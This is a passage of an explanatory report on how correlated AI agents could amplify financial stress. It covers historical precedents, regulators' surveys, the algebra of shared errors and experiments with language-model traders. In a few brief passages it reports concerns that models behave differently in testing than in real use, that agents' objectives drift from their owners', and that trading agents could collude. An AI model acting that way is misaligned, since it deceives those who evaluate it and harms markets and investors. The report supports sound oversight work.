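# Safeguards against correlated AI behaviour in finance: stress tests, circuit breakers and automatic reductions in autonomy

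## What the safeguards are meant to prevent

Banks, funds and trading firms are giving more of their work to AI systems, many of which depend on the same few models, data feeds and cloud services. Even when each system works as its owner intended, together they can cause damage because they may all fail, or sell, at the same moment. The main safeguards against this are stress tests, trading halts and automatic reductions in what an AI system may do on its own.

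In a hypothetical case, six bond funds each hold £30 million of bonds issued by one retailer, and a news agency reports that the retailer will restate its accounts. Each fund runs an AI agent, a system that carries out a chain of actions, such as placing orders, without a person approving each one. All six agents pass the story through the same foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model on which many firms build their own applications), get back roughly the same interpretation, and start to sell. On an ordinary day, £60 million of these bonds change hands, so one fund's sale would have taken up half a day's trading. The six sales together come to £180 million, or three days' trading, within minutes.

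The outcome then depends on liquidity, meaning how much an investor can sell quickly without pushing the price down far. Dealers buy about the first £20 million, see more sellers behind, lower their bids and after a while stop quoting. The price drops well below anything the accounting news would justify. A seventh fund, which uses no AI, has borrowed against the same bonds. Its lender asks for more collateral, and the fund sells to raise the cash. This is called forced selling, because a lender, a wave of withdrawals or a rule compels the sale regardless of what the seller thinks the bonds are worth.

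Correlated behaviour means separate AI systems acting in the same direction at the same time, whether or not they communicate. The six agents never exchanged a message, but sharing a model was enough to make them act alike. A common provider is a supplier of models, data, cloud computing or risk software on which several institutions depend, directly or through other suppliers. The model's developer and the news agency are both common providers here, and a false story from the agency would have set off the same sales as a true one. Some of the selling is reasonable, because bad accounts are a good reason to pay less for a bond. The safeguards are aimed at the rest of the fall in price, which comes from too many sellers meeting too few buyers.

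### Two precedents without AI

Portfolio insurance was a rule for selling shares as they fell, which pension funds and other large investors adopted in the 1980s to limit their losses. In one version, the fund sets a floor, say 90 on a portfolio of 100, and holds shares worth five times the gap between the portfolio's value and the floor. It starts with 50 in shares and 50 in cash. If the market drops 10%, the shares are worth 45, the portfolio 95 and the gap 5, so the rule now allows only 25 in shares and the fund sells 20. This is prudent for one fund, but by October 1987 investors with $60 billion to $90 billion in shares followed such rules, according to the Brady Commission, the presidential task force that investigated the crash. US share prices fell by about 10% between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October. The commission estimated that the rules required some $12 billion of sales over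 those three days, but these investors had sold less than $4 billion, which left a large backlog. On Monday 19 October they sold about $4 billion of stock index futures and nearly $2 billion of shares, and the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. Economists still dispute how much of that fall to blame on portfolio insurance, since prices also fell sharply in countries where hardly anybody used it, but it probably amplified the crash more than it caused it.

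In August 2007, losses spread through a group of quantitative equity funds but barely showed in the market as a whole. These funds buy shares that a statistical model ranks as cheap, bet against a similar value of shares that it ranks as expensive, and borrow to enlarge the small gains. Their risk rules require them to cut positions when losses mount, which is prudent for a single fund. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT reconstructed the week in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) by running a simple strategy of this type on the actual share prices. The strategy lost 6.85% over the three days from 7 to 9 August and made 5.92% on the 10th. With eight dollars of positions for each dollar of capital, the three-day loss came to about a quarter of the capital. They infer from the returns that one large fund sold out in a hurry, that its sales hurt every fund with similar holdings,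 and that those funds then cut their positions too. The S&P 500 index rose on both 7 and 8 August, so anyone watching only the index on those days would have seen nothing wrong. A fund that obeyed its loss limit on Thursday the 9th also missed Friday's rebound, which made its loss permanent.

The same pattern appeared in 2026. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that hedge funds had amplified moves in UK government bond yields by cutting their borrowing during the worst volatility after the outbreak of the Middle East conflict. The market absorbed the sales, partly because the repo market, where investors borrow cash against bonds, kept working. Simultaneous selling need not cause a collapse if someone has the cash and is willing to buy.

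None of this needed AI, but AI could worsen the familiar sources of systemic risk, such as borrowing, common exposures and promises of quick repayment backed by slow-selling assets. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, ranks the features of AI that could do so. It puts the difficulty of monitoring AI first, the small number of providers second and the uniformity of models third, with speed further down. That order fits the two precedents rather well. The logic of portfolio insurance was public, and an outsider could have estimated the sales that a given fall would trigger. The quantitative managers of 2007 at least knew that rivals used similar methods. When firms share a foundation model, however, the similarity may come from the supplier's training process, which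 none of the firms chose and few can inspect.

### How much AI does on its own today

Most AI in finance is not used for trading. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a worldwide survey, found that 79% of industry respondents were at least piloting AI for process automation, 75% for software engineering, 74% for customer support, 58% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling. These uses can still produce correlated behaviour. If many lenders score borrowers with similar models, they may refuse the same borrowers in the same month, and no exchange would detect it.

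The most detailed account of AI in trading is *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body whose members are market firms. Practitioners described three uses of AI to the FMSB. Support tools draft research or turn a client's chat message into a trade ticket. Input modules, the use practitioners mentioned most often, forecast prices, volumes or liquidity for an execution program that otherwise contains no AI. In the third group, AI is part of the system's logic, for instance by choosing where to send an order. The FMSB found no generative AI in direct trading applications and no AI that trades with full autonomy. Controls that do not rely on AI, such as price limits and maximum order sizes, apply to the model's output before it reaches the market.

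"No full autonomy" still allows a firm to automate most of its trading decisions, as the FMSB notes many already do. A person supervises the system and can step in, but nobody approves each order. An execution program that uses an AI forecast can therefore sell at the same time as fifty similar programs, even if a trader is watching each one.

The best figures on agents come from the fourth survey by UK regulators, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank ran jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported the following shares of those 105 firms (a firm can appear in several rows).

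| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a human decision | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy: a person must approve certain actions | 22% |
| Start and execute actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a *Financial Times* story of 13 November.

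Other evidence suggests that agents have somewhat more freedom. CIO Dive cited a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The degree of autonomy was not stated, so this is hard to compare with the UK figures. If executing actions within predefined rules counts, the UK equivalent would be 46 out of 80, or 57.5%. Firms may also be under-reporting. Ahead of a Boston bond-trading conference, Barnes (2026), in *FILS US 2026*, found that firms described live use in core investment and trading work as limited, but thought the panels might show only the more conservative end of what firms were building. The UK survey also relies on firms' own answers, and the regulators presented it as evidence about the participants, not the whole industry.

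In the six-fund case, the agents' freedom to sell is still mostly hypothetical, but the shared dependence already exists. According to DIGIT, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems UK firms rated as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, and the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported.

### The Bank of England's position

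The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* paper on AI raised the possibility that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and react similarly under stress. Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, later applied this concern to agents in *Agents of change*, a speech of 30 June. She said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond alike to the same prompts or triggers, they could amplify volatility during stress, and more so if their objectives drift from the ones their owners set. For Breeden, financial stability is therefore no longer only a question of whether each firm uses its models well, but also of whether the system as a whole can observe and contain the resulting behaviour.

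Breeden also doubted that firms could realistically have a person check everything their agents do. If a trading system sends 10,000 orders a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the checking takes about 83 hours. That would occupy ten people all day, and most orders would be stale before anybody approved them. Human approval might not help anyway. In August 2007 people were free to overrule their models, and many chose to sell, because selling looked right from inside a single fund.

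By November the Bank of England was writing more urgently about the technology, though not about its current use in markets. In that month's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), its Financial Policy Committee pointed to more sophisticated agents and to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and in groups. It also said that common technologies and providers were deepening connections across the financial system. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee considered the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, and wanted safeguards to grow with the authority that firms grant them. It was concerned about deposits as well as securities, because agents that move money quickly between accounts and investments could give a bank's treasury, which manages its cash and funding,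 less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, warned that month that trading agents could also collude and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The FCA's *Mills Review* similarly says that as AI moves from recommending actions to taking them, the risk shifts from harm within one firm towards harm across the system.

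### What each safeguard can reach

Before any money is at risk, a firm can test its systems by feeding them an invented shock, cutting off a provider or planting a false news story, and watching what they do. It cannot see what other firms would do. Portfolio insurance would have passed a test inside any single fund, because it is easy to sell 20 out of 45 into a deep market near the last price. The rule fails only when someone collects information from many institutions, adds up all the funds' sales and finds $12 billion in three days. Even a joint test covers only the shocks that its designers thought of. There is also evidence that some AI models behave differently in testing than in real use, a problem Breeden also raised. A supplier may update its model after the test, and DIGIT reported that only around half of the UK firms had ongoing monitoring.

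Trading halts take effect during the event. A circuit breaker is a rule fixed in advance that pauses or limits trading when a measured quantity, usually a price, crosses a threshold. It does so whether a shared model, a false story or genuine bad news moved the price, and the pause gives people time to find out which. A kill switch stops only one system or one firm and cancels its outstanding orders. Neither brings in new buyers, and both leave some cases uncovered. Corporate bonds like the retailer's trade largely by negotiation between dealers and funds, so no exchange can pause the whole market in them. An index-wide breaker would also have done nothing on 7 and 8 August 2007, because the index was rising. Cecchetti and colleagues still want authorities to strengthen circuit breakers, and Breeden raised the idea of market-wide guardrails for faulty AI models.

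The remaining safeguard limits the AI system's autonomy level, which is how much it may do without human approval. The level can range from acting freely within limits to giving advice only, and a firm can arrange for it to drop automatically as uncertainty grows. An agent whose inputs no longer resemble anything in its training data might first lose the right to place large orders, then the right to place any, while a fallback (a simpler rule, a second system or a human process) takes over. This safeguard can cover bonds, loans and payments, which a trading halt cannot. It requires staff who can take on the work at short notice and a usable measure of uncertainty, but six agents built on one model may all register low uncertainty while making the same mistake. An agent that can no longer sell without approval usually cannot buy without it either, so restricting the six funds' agents helps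 only if other investors are still willing to trade.

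## How similar AI systems produce a market-wide move

A large market may one day contain thousands of AI agents, rather than just six funds. If the agents made independent mistakes, most of the mistakes would cancel out, because some agents would sell too much while others sold too little. The mistakes stop cancelling out when the agents all make the same one, or when they react to a price fall that their own selling caused. Simple algebra can describe both problems.

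### Why errors stop cancelling

An agent's residual action is the difference between what it does and what the facts justify. Suppose the accounting news justifies each fund selling £10 million of the retailer's bonds. An agent that sells all £30 million has sold £20 million too much, and one that sells nothing has sold £10 million too little. Residual correlation, written ρ, measures how closely the residual actions of two systems move together. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always move in step.

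Take N agents whose residuals all have the same variance σ² (a measure of how widely they scatter) and the same correlation ρ with one another. The variance of their total contains σ² once for each agent, and ρσ² once for each of the N(N−1) ways of matching one agent with another. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average residual:

[Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As more agents join, (1−ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero, which is ordinary diversification. The term ρσ² does not contain N, so it is the same for ten agents or ten million. The number of matches between agents grows about as fast as N², so dividing by N² does not remove what the agents have in common. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) call ρσ² a risk floor in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*.

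The effective number of decision-makers expresses the same thing more intuitively, as the number of independent actors whose average behaviour would vary as much as the correlated group's. The average of n independent actors has variance σ²/n, and setting this equal to the expression above gives n = N/[1+(N−1)ρ]. With 100 agents and a ρ of 0.3, n is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Ten agents with the same correlation count as 2.7, and a million still count as only 3.3, because n approaches 1/ρ as N grows. Even at a ρ of 0.05, which a firm comparing two systems might well dismiss as noise, 100 agents count as about 17.

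The floor can also rise if agents respond to each other's actions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a theoretical paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, derives a similar floor for the harm from a shared model and then lets agents defer to their peers. When agents are more likely to act because others are acting, they spread each other's errors. This raises both the average harm and the part of it that adding more agents cannot dilute. If deference grows under stress, the agents acquire a common source of error even without a shared shock. The parameters are illustrative, so the result is a reason to look for deference among agents, but not evidence that it exists.

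### How a fall feeds on itself

When systems react to a price move, their trades can move the price further. Loop gain, written κ, is the size of that further move as a fraction of the move that triggered it. If a 2% fall triggers sales that push the price down another 1%, κ is 0.5. That 1% fall triggers a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the total approaches 4%. The total move is the original move multiplied by 1 + κ + κ² + …, which equals 1/(1−κ) when κ is below 1. A κ of 0.5 therefore doubles a move, 0.8 multiplies it by five, and 0.9 multiplies it by ten. When κ reaches 1, the sum has no limit.

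*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), an independent researcher's simulation of AI wealth managers, breaks the gain, κ, into three parts: how strongly a rule reacts to prices, how much of the market follows it, and how far a given sale moves the price. The portfolio insurer described earlier sold 20 out of a portfolio of 100 after a 10% fall, or 2% of its portfolio for each 1% fall. If funds with this rule own 5% of the market, a 1% fall makes them sell 0.1% of the whole market. If buyers are scarce enough that these sales push the price down another 0.5%, κ is 0.5. If the rule became more popular and funds using it owned 10% of the market, κ would reach 1 and the fall would never settle, even though the rule itself had not changed.

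The effect in real markets is probably smaller than this arithmetic implies. The arithmetic assumes that every extra sale moves the price by the same amount, but in the impact law Kohli uses for the full simulation, four times the sales only doubles the effect. The gain therefore falls as a cascade grows, although it rises again when the market becomes more volatile. Kohli also ran a deliberately harsh version in which every extra sale moved the price equally and every account followed an automatic risk rule. With agents holding up to a fifth of the market, the estimated gain reached only 0.06, enough to make a fall about 6% larger. The doubling and fivefold cases show how steeply the multiplier rises, but they are not estimates for any actual market.

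Residual correlation makes the initial wave of selling larger than it should be, and loop gain determines how much the selling grows afterwards. A high gain is dangerous even if the first seller is a single fund that uses no AI.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The most direct measurement of ρ for language models comes from Ross and colleagues at MIT and Harvard. In September 2026 they reported giving seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers ran each model five times per scenario and averaged its trades. They then used a regression to remove the part of the trades explained by the price gap, and correlated the remainder across all 21 pairs of models.

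The more capable the two models in a pair were, the more their residuals moved together, whether general capability was measured by a knowledge and reasoning test or by a ranking based on users' votes. Capability and whether the models shared a provider together explained 58% of the variation between pairs using the test and 47.5% using the ranking. Sharing a provider had no significant effect. A single model's residuals had a variance of 0.021, and averaging across any number of such models would leave at least 0.010, almost half. Even an unlimited number of them would therefore count as only about two independent decision-makers.

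Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated errors. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the errors are correlated. The seven models came from a list of eight, two from each of four companies, so only three of the 21 pairs share a provider, which is too few to rule out a sizeable provider effect. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the pairs aren't independent observations, and the link with capability may look more certain than it is.

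The level of the floor is also uncertain. The regression removed only the response to the price gap, so if two models sensibly traded on the same analyst's opinion, their agreement was counted as residual. Averaging five runs also removed some of the random variation that a live agent, acting on a single run, would show. Both choices probably push the measured correlation up. On the other hand, newer models have overtaken Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model tested. If similarity continues to rise with capability, today's best models are more alike than the ones in the study.

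#### When agreement helps and when it hurts

The same team then simulated a market to test how the agreement affects prices. The market ran for 100 rounds and had one asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. Noise traders bought and sold at random, and a market maker quoted prices. Copies of one language model, which saw a slightly inaccurate reading of the true value, replaced a growing share of the noise traders. The team recorded the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

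With accurate information, all three language models tested improved the market, and tracking error fell steadily as their share rose. With no noise traders left, the error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Error was lower for models that traded more aggressively on a given gap, and Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, traded the least aggressively.

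In a further experiment, every agent read eight pieces of market commentary in every round. When the commentary was generic and pointed in no consistent direction, the models still beat the noise traders. When all eight pieces falsely asserted that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, tracking error instead grew with the models' share of the market, reaching five to seven times the level in a market with only noise traders. Every order pushed the price towards the true value under generic commentary, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so under false commentary.

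This was a severe test. The commentary was unanimous and constant, and it told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures obedience. It resembles a hacked news feed more than a rumour, which other sources usually contradict before long. Each setting was also run only three times. Still, the two experiments together suggest that agreement is not a fault in itself. The agents' readiness to act on a shared signal made prices accurate in one market and wrong in the other, so a safeguard that simply forced agents to disagree would lose some accuracy on ordinary days.

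### Experiments in which language models diverged

Language models do not always move together. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper of May 2026 by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, describes an experiment in which each AI investor's best choice depends on what the others do. Fifty investors each own one share of a fund, and 30 of them must decide whether to withdraw their money now or wait. Those who withdraw receive 1 each, but the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay each of them, so every withdrawal hurts those who stay. Those who wait receive up to 2θ each, where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments from 0 to 1.

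Leaving is always better when θ is below 0.5, and waiting is always better when it is above 0.77. Between those values, everybody leaving and everybody waiting are both stable outcomes. At 0.6, for example, an investor who waits gets 1.2 if nobody leaves but only about 0.79 if the other 29 do, and the break-even point is 20 departures.

The researchers compared two kinds of AI. One was Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a running score for each action, usually picks the action with the higher score, and adjusts that score after each payoff. The other was a language model, DeepSeek's R1, which they called separately for each of the 30 investors, using the same instructions each time.

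All the Q-learners left when θ was below about 0.56 and waited when it was above. The language models also agreed when the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong, but split in the middle range. Their written reasoning suggests that they split because they made different predictions about the other copies. Some predicted that the others would settle on the outcome that was best for everyone, and waited. Others predicted caution, or gave the two outcomes equal odds, and left. The instructions gave no reason to prefer one prediction to another, so tiny numerical differences between calls were enough to make copies of the same model choose differently.

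The results changed when the researchers added a risk of default while keeping the average payoff the same. The fund's investments now returned double with probability θ and otherwise nothing. The language models hardly reacted, since they reasoned from average payoffs. The Q-learners pulled out of sound funds and switched to waiting only at a θ of roughly 0.85.

Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. Each default cuts a Q-learner's score for waiting by a tenth. At a θ of 0.8, waiting is worth 1.6 on average if nobody leaves. Five defaults in a row lower the score from 1.6 to below 1, the score for leaving. The chance of five in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but training lasted 500,000 rounds. After such a run, the program seldom waits, so it seldom gets the returns that would raise the score again.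 Slower learning only delayed the problem. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by Anand and colleagues for the ECB's research bulletin, contrasts this result, in which coordination cost the algorithms money, with earlier experiments in which algorithms learned to collude for profit.

#### Less herding than finance professionals

Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, studied herding, in which traders disregard their own information to follow the market. The two Federal Reserve economists repeated a 2009 experiment that had used 32 finance professionals in London, but replaced the people with four language models (two versions of Claude, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro). Each trader chooses whether to buy, sell or do nothing with an asset that will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Before choosing, the trader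 sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time.

In one version of the game, where herding is never the best choice, the models never herded and traded on their own signal in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the other version, the price responds slowly to trades, so after a series of purchases, buying can be worthwhile even with a bad signal. The table gives the results for that second version, including a run in which Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was the best choice.

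| Share of decisions | Finance professionals | Language models | Language models told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traded on their own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Herded | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Herding was the most profitable choice | 39.5% | 36.6% | 81.5% |

(The figure of 6.2% is partly a reconstruction, because the 2009 study did not report herding in this form.)

The models mostly ignored the crowd, rather than resisting it out of good judgement. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 used only its own signal, valuing the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one. Taking the earlier trades into account, the values were 96 and 83, both above the price, so buying was right in either case. The instructions that produced herding in 47% of decisions are also closer to what a trading firm would use, since a firm would presumably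 tune its agents for profit.

The models' rationality also depended on the colours used to present the news. When green meant good news and red meant bad, they traded on their signal 98.5% of the time. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, this dropped to 50.8%, and the models traded in the wrong direction in a quarter of decisions.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from whether the agents received the same information. Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same text, while Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own signal. If all 32 agents received the same signal and each followed its signal 97% of the time, nearly all would make the same trade. Only about half of the professionals followed their signals that consistently, so their trades would have varied more. Low herding in one experiment is therefore compatible with high correlation in the other, and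 the two may even have the same cause. In the 2025 version of their paper, Hansen and Lee describe their definition of herding as narrower than the usual worry about AI and leave the effects of a shared model to other research.

Ross and colleagues split the residual into three parts: one that models from the same family share because of their design and training, one that all agents share because they face the same circumstances, and one peculiar to each agent. Mixing model families removes only the part due to design and training. In the false-commentary experiment, the shared circumstances outweighed everything else. Giving agents private signals, as in Hansen and Lee's game, removes most of those shared circumstances.

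How much the copies agree also depends on the type of problem. In the ECB experiment, all 30 copies gave the right answer when it was clear, and they disagreed only when two outcomes were equally defensible. When the researchers replaced the exact value of θ with slightly inaccurate private readings, the language models all reasoned the same way and chose to leave if their reading fell below a cut-off. In one such round, 16 left and 14 waited, only because their readings differed. A common data feed would have removed that difference.

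The outcome also depends on the choice of model and instructions. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put language models in a type of laboratory market where people usually create bubbles. The models kept prices near the true value, and their final portfolios were more alike than those of human traders. Yet *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found bubbles and familiar human biases in a market of language models, and found that rewording the instructions could shrink the bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found outcomes so varied that it was hard to predict whether a bubble would form. A result for one model under one set of instructions may therefore not apply to the next release.

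The situation of the six bond funds most closely resembles the experiment by Ross and colleagues. The funds use the same model to read the same public story, and the story gives a clear reason to sell. If the decision were instead whether to withdraw cash from a troubled fund before other investors do, the ECB experiment would be the better guide, and the outcome would depend heavily on whether the agents had learned by trial and error or reasoned from a prompt.

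### Shared views and shared automation

The agents described so far differ in how they form a view of an asset. Kohli's simulation, dated 30 October 2026, also models what happens after an agent forms its view. In the simulation, this later stage matters more for a market-wide fall than how the view is formed.

Kohli models wealth management for ordinary clients, whose money AI agents manage day by day. The market consists of 20 large US companies, with returns drawn from their history between 1990 and 2022. Each agent is assigned to a model provider. Its view of each share combines a consensus common to all providers, the provider's own interpretation, the client's circumstances and recent returns. The agent updates the portfolio when the client opens a conversation. The chance of that is 10% after a flat day and 25% after a move of typical size.

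An automatic risk check runs every day, whether or not the client talks to the agent. Half the accounts have a volatility target, so an account with a target of 12% halves its shareholdings if its estimated volatility doubles to 24%. Three in ten have a rule that halves their exposure after a 15% loss from their peak. The agents trade at once, their net orders move prices, and the new prices feed into the next day's risk check.

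For comparison, Kohli simulated a conventional automated adviser with identical views. It checks each client's risk only at a review every 21 trading days, with review dates staggered across clients. Kohli measured harm by tail liquidation, the five-day market-wide fall caused by the agents themselves that only 1% of periods exceed. It was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large under the AI agents as under the periodic adviser, depending on how much of the market they managed. These ratios are averages of three runs. At a 5% market share the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79, so the evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

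Tail liquidation rose from 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Ordinary volatility rose only from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% with the largest share, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would have missed the rise in liquidation. Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing a tenth of the market and found that they do more harm in fast crashes. They deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, but made the 2008 trough slightly shallower because they sold early and had started buying back before the bottom.

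#### Crowding in one share, selling across the market

Kohli estimates that the views of all these agents amount to only about 2.0 independent investors, given that one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Spreading clients evenly over very many providers would raise the figure only to 3.5. Yet moving from independent views to a single provider left tail liquidation flat or slightly lower.

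A view usually favours one share over another, so an agent with a favourable view of a company buys its shares and sells something else to pay for them. When many agents agree, they crowd into the same shares and out of others, but there is little net selling across the market as a whole. When Kohli gave the agents stronger views, the extreme five-day moves they caused in single shares grew from 3.9% to 4.85%, while tail liquidation barely changed, going from 1.95% to 1.86%. The automatic rules instead cut all shares together, and they do it at about the same time, whichever company's model formed the views, because every account's rule responds to the same market volatility.

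This distinction is useful, but the simulation partly builds it in. Kohli's agents adjust their portfolios around a fixed long-term share of equities, which limits how far a change of opinion can lead them to leave the market. A shared view that equities in general are overpriced could still move the whole market, and the whole market did fall when Kohli fed a false pessimistic signal to every provider at once. The result therefore applies to everyday differences of opinion about companies. It does not contradict the false-commentary experiment, which had only one asset, so agents could not switch to another.

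The figure of 2.0 is also uncertain. It relies on the correlation between models from Ross and colleagues, which is itself in doubt, and assumes that 40% of the variation in views comes from the client's own circumstances. If the true share were 80%, the same formula would give about six. Either way, the effective number of views was a poor guide to market-wide selling in this simulation. The size of the daily swings in the agents' combined buying and selling was a better guide.

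In the bond example, the shared model led six funds to sell the same issuer's debt. The damage would spread to the bonds of healthy companies only if something made funds sell those too, such as a risk limit that reacts to the rise in volatility or a lender's demand for collateral.

### What simulated markets leave out

These experiments leave out some of the dangers of a real market. The market maker in Ross and colleagues' simulation never stopped quoting or widened the 0.5% gap between buying and selling prices, whereas dealers in a falling market often do both. Kohli's clients do not borrow, so no lender can force them to sell, although forced selling caused much of the damage in August 2007. Neither experiment includes bonds or loans, whose prices move further than those of large US shares in a sale of the same size.

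Other omissions make the danger look greater. The experiments include no investor who notices that the agents are selling for mechanical reasons and buys at the low price, though Kohli adds that such an investor might instead sell ahead of the agents and make things worse. The language models also traded without the price limits and maximum order sizes that the FMSB found trading firms applying to AI, and without a person who could stop them.

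The agents are also simplified. Kohli's agents follow written rules and are not language models. Ross and colleagues filled each market with copies of one model, so they did not test how a mixture of models would behave, and Q-learners and language models never interacted in the ECB experiment. In practice, firms would add their own data, instructions and fine-tuning to a foundation model, which might make the agents more different or tune them all towards the same profitable trades.

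Researchers lack the live trading data that could settle some of this. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model trading agents, found no study that recorded coordination across firms in a live market. Economists have long had statistical measures of herding in real trades, but none of the surveyed studies had applied them to AI agents.

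## Testing for reliance on common providers

A bank cannot see its rivals' trades, but it can find out which suppliers its own AI systems depend on and what happens when one of them fails. It first traces these dependencies on paper, then cuts off or alters one supplier at a time. Tracing is difficult because the bank may have no contract with the supplier that matters most.

### Tracing each function to its suppliers

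The trace starts with functions, which are tasks the bank would miss if they stopped, such as pricing bonds or checking payments for fraud. For each function, staff record the foundation model it uses, the exact version, and whether that version is fixed or changes with every new release. They also record the data feeds, the risk software that turns prices into limits, and the cloud region, which is the group of data centres where the system runs.

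The region matters because one region can fail while the rest of the provider's network keeps working. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites a cloud outage in October 2025 that affected numerous financial firms. The fault began in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia but disrupted online banking at British banks, including Lloyds. An inventory that listed only "Amazon" would not have shown that these banks depended on that region.

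Next, the bank asks each supplier the same questions about its own suppliers, and continues until it reaches the companies that run the models and the hardware. If a supplier will not answer, staff record the component as unknown and assume other functions may share it. Finally, they sort the table by component, so that each model, feed and region appears beside every function that uses it.

Few firms can do this well. According to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026), only 24% of respondents to the 2026 UK survey reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had bought, compared with 77% for the systems they had built. For bought systems, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all reported systems but most of the highly material ones, so firms often lack deep knowledge of their most important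 systems. The amount of work also varies greatly between firms, since almost half reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten firms with the most had 43% of the total.

Vendors may not know the answers either. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why a regulated firm may be unaware of a risk further up the supply chain. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' components interact. These legal researchers at Queen Mary University of London conclude that regulation has to reach developers and integrators as well as the firms that use AI. Microsoft, a major supplier to banks, funded the work, although the conclusion would mean more regulation for companies like it.

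#### Two vendors, one model

Suppose a bank's bond desk uses a tool from vendor A that reads company news and recommends trades. The bank's risk department uses a tool from vendor B to decide whether to reduce exposure to the same companies. The contracts name both vendors but no foundation model. Tracing the tools' dependencies shows the following.

| | News tool (vendor A) | Risk tool (vendor B) |
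|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | X, bought from its developer | X, adapted by a subcontractor |
| Version | Fixed at the June release | Changes with each new release |
| News feed | Agency N | Agency N, through a data reseller |
| Cloud region | Provider P, Dublin | Provider Q, London |
| Risk software | None | The bank's own |

If model X misreads a retailer's accounts, the news tool recommends selling and the risk tool recommends a lower limit. The bank would probably take the second recommendation as independent support for the first, although both come from the same mistake. Using two clouds protects the bank against a failed data centre but not against an error in the model both tools use. The tools also run different versions of X, so an update would reach the risk tool first, and the two might then disagree for reasons unrelated to the retailer.

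The bank can check the vendors' answers by giving both tools a few hundred ambiguous stories. If they make the same unusual mistakes, they may share a model. Shared mistakes are only weak evidence, because Ross and colleagues found that capable models from rival companies also make many of the same errors.

### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl index, the usual measure of concentration, is the sum of the providers' squared shares. It equals 1 when one provider supplies everything and 1/n when n providers have equal shares, so dividing 1 by the index gives an equivalent number of equal-sized providers.

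Say the bank has ten AI-supported functions. Vendors A and B supply three each, and vendors C and D supply two each. The index by vendor is 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.26. But A and B both use model X, while C uses model Y and D uses model Z. Every vendor except B runs on cloud provider P.

| Layer | Shares of functions | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal providers |
|---|---|---|---|
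| Vendors | 30%, 30%, 20%, 20% | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| Models | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
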